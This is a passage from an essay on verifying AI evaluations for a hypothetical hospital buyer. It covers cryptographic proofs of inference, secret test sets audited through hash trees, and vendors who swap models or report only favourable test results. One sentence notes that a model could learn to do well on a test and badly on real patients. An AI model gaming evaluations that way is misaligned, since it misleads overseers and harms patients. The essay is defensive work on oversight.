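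The developer converts the model's calculations into a list of equations. For each test question, it produces a proof that the answer satisfies these equations for weights with a published hash. It can publish all the proofs, or combine them into one that reveals only the final score. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights could produce it.

South and colleagues wanted to guard against a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a company tests a carefully adjusted model and then serves customers a different one. Random challenges could detect this. Suppose a vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of the invented hospital's drafts. If the hospital challenged 60 drafts at random, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model. The vendor could not produce a valid proof for that draft unless the approved model could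 have written the same text.

In 2024 the method was far too slow for this. Proving a single step of output from a language model with only 250,000 parameters (its adjustable numbers) took 46 minutes. The proof also relied on random numbers generated in a public ceremony, and on at least one participant having destroyed their part.

The technique has improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method checks a path of calculations through the network instead of all of them, and a user can check the proof in about 12 milliseconds. In November, Solberg (2026) described a system in *Sable* that proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. If each of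 the invented hospital's 400 reviewed drafts were that long, proving them all would cost about $26 and take about ten hours, compared with the 110 hours that clinicians spend reviewing them.

| System | Largest language model tested | Reported cost or speed | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per proof | One honest participant in the setup |
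| Attestable Audits, 2025 | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Trust in Amazon's hardware |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve, 2026, as Solberg describes it | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | By default, checks one token per proof |

FlashProve, which comes from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. Solberg built a rival system, so the comparison may not be neutral. Sable's proofs would gradually expose a secret model's weights, after roughly 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models.

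Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. AI models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. The proof needs an exact calculation, so both systems replace the decimals with whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of newer models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals. But the proof helps a hospital only if the vendor serves the whole-number version, and the institute would have to test that version too.

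Song avoids the conversion by committing to the model as the vendor runs it and checking randomly chosen parts of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. The guarantee is looser, since at the default settings a vendor could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the output tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof that its newest version protects secret information is unfinished.

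I would not ask a hospital to depend on any of these systems yet. The two from November are weeks old, and an error in such complicated software could make a false proof look valid. They are promising for open models, where an outsider can rerun the calculation to check the proof. In every case, a model could still have learned to do well on the test and badly on real patients.

### Secret test questions

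NIST's 2026 testbed uses sequestered data, meaning test material that developers cannot see and so cannot train their models on. NIST has long tested facial recognition in a similar way. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images it does not share.

Keeping the test secret makes a score more believable, but it leaves the hospital less able to judge whether the test suits its task. Nobody at the hospital can read the questions, repeat the test or spot a wrong answer in the marking scheme. If the institute reports a 1% error rate on patient cases it keeps secret, the hospital has to trust the institute's description of those patients.

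The institute can reduce this problem without publishing the test. Before testing begins, it could arrange the 2,000 fictional patients in a hash tree and publish the top hash. Each patient's file would include a long random number, so that nobody could confirm a guess about its contents by hashing the guess. After the test, an outside auditor would pick 50 patients at random for the institute to reveal. With each one, the institute would provide about 11 hashes to prove that the patient was part of the original set. The hospital's clinicians could then read the 50 files and compare them with their own patients, while the other 1,950 stayed secret.

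This could miss rare flaws. If 1% of the marking scheme was wrong, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 50 revealed cases was affected. An outside expert with access to the whole test should therefore check it as well.

Keeping questions secret is also difficult when the model runs on a vendor's computers, because the vendor receives every question the institute sends. The institute can use an enclave, rely on a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the questions, or write new questions for each round. New questions make it harder to compare results over time, so some questions should appear in two consecutive rounds.

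### How a genuine statement can mislead

The easiest misuse is to quote a narrow result as an approval. A supplier might advertise that Model A was "tested by the government's AI institute" when the test covered only its ability to help with cyberattacks. The claim would be true, but a hospital might still conclude that the drafts were safe. The institute should state plainly, next to the result and inside the signed text, what it did not test, and require anyone who quotes the result to link to the full statement. It should also publicly correct misleading advertisements.

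A result may also stay in use after the system is updated. The supplier could keep version 4.2's statement in its sales material long after version 4.3 arrived, and the signature would still be valid. An expiry date limits this but cannot prevent it, since an update may come the day after the institute signs. The hospital's software should link each statement to the version in its current performance record and flag any mismatch. If the hospital cannot find out which version it is using, a short expiry period is safer, even though it means more testing for the institute.

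Reporting only favourable results is the hardest misuse to detect from a single document. Suppose Model A's true error rate is 3% and the supplier pays for five separate tests of 400 drafts each. There is a 36% chance that at least one test finds seven errors or fewer, a rate of 1.75% or less. The supplier could send hospitals the statement for that test without mentioning the other four.

The log can expose this if the institute enters every test before it starts and later adds the result or the reason the test was stopped. The hospital could then search for Model A and find five tests instead of one. Some results will have to stay secret, such as those that describe how to make a weapon, but the log can still show that the test took place. The institute, not the developer, should decide which results to withhold. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to provide every published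 statement about the version it sells.
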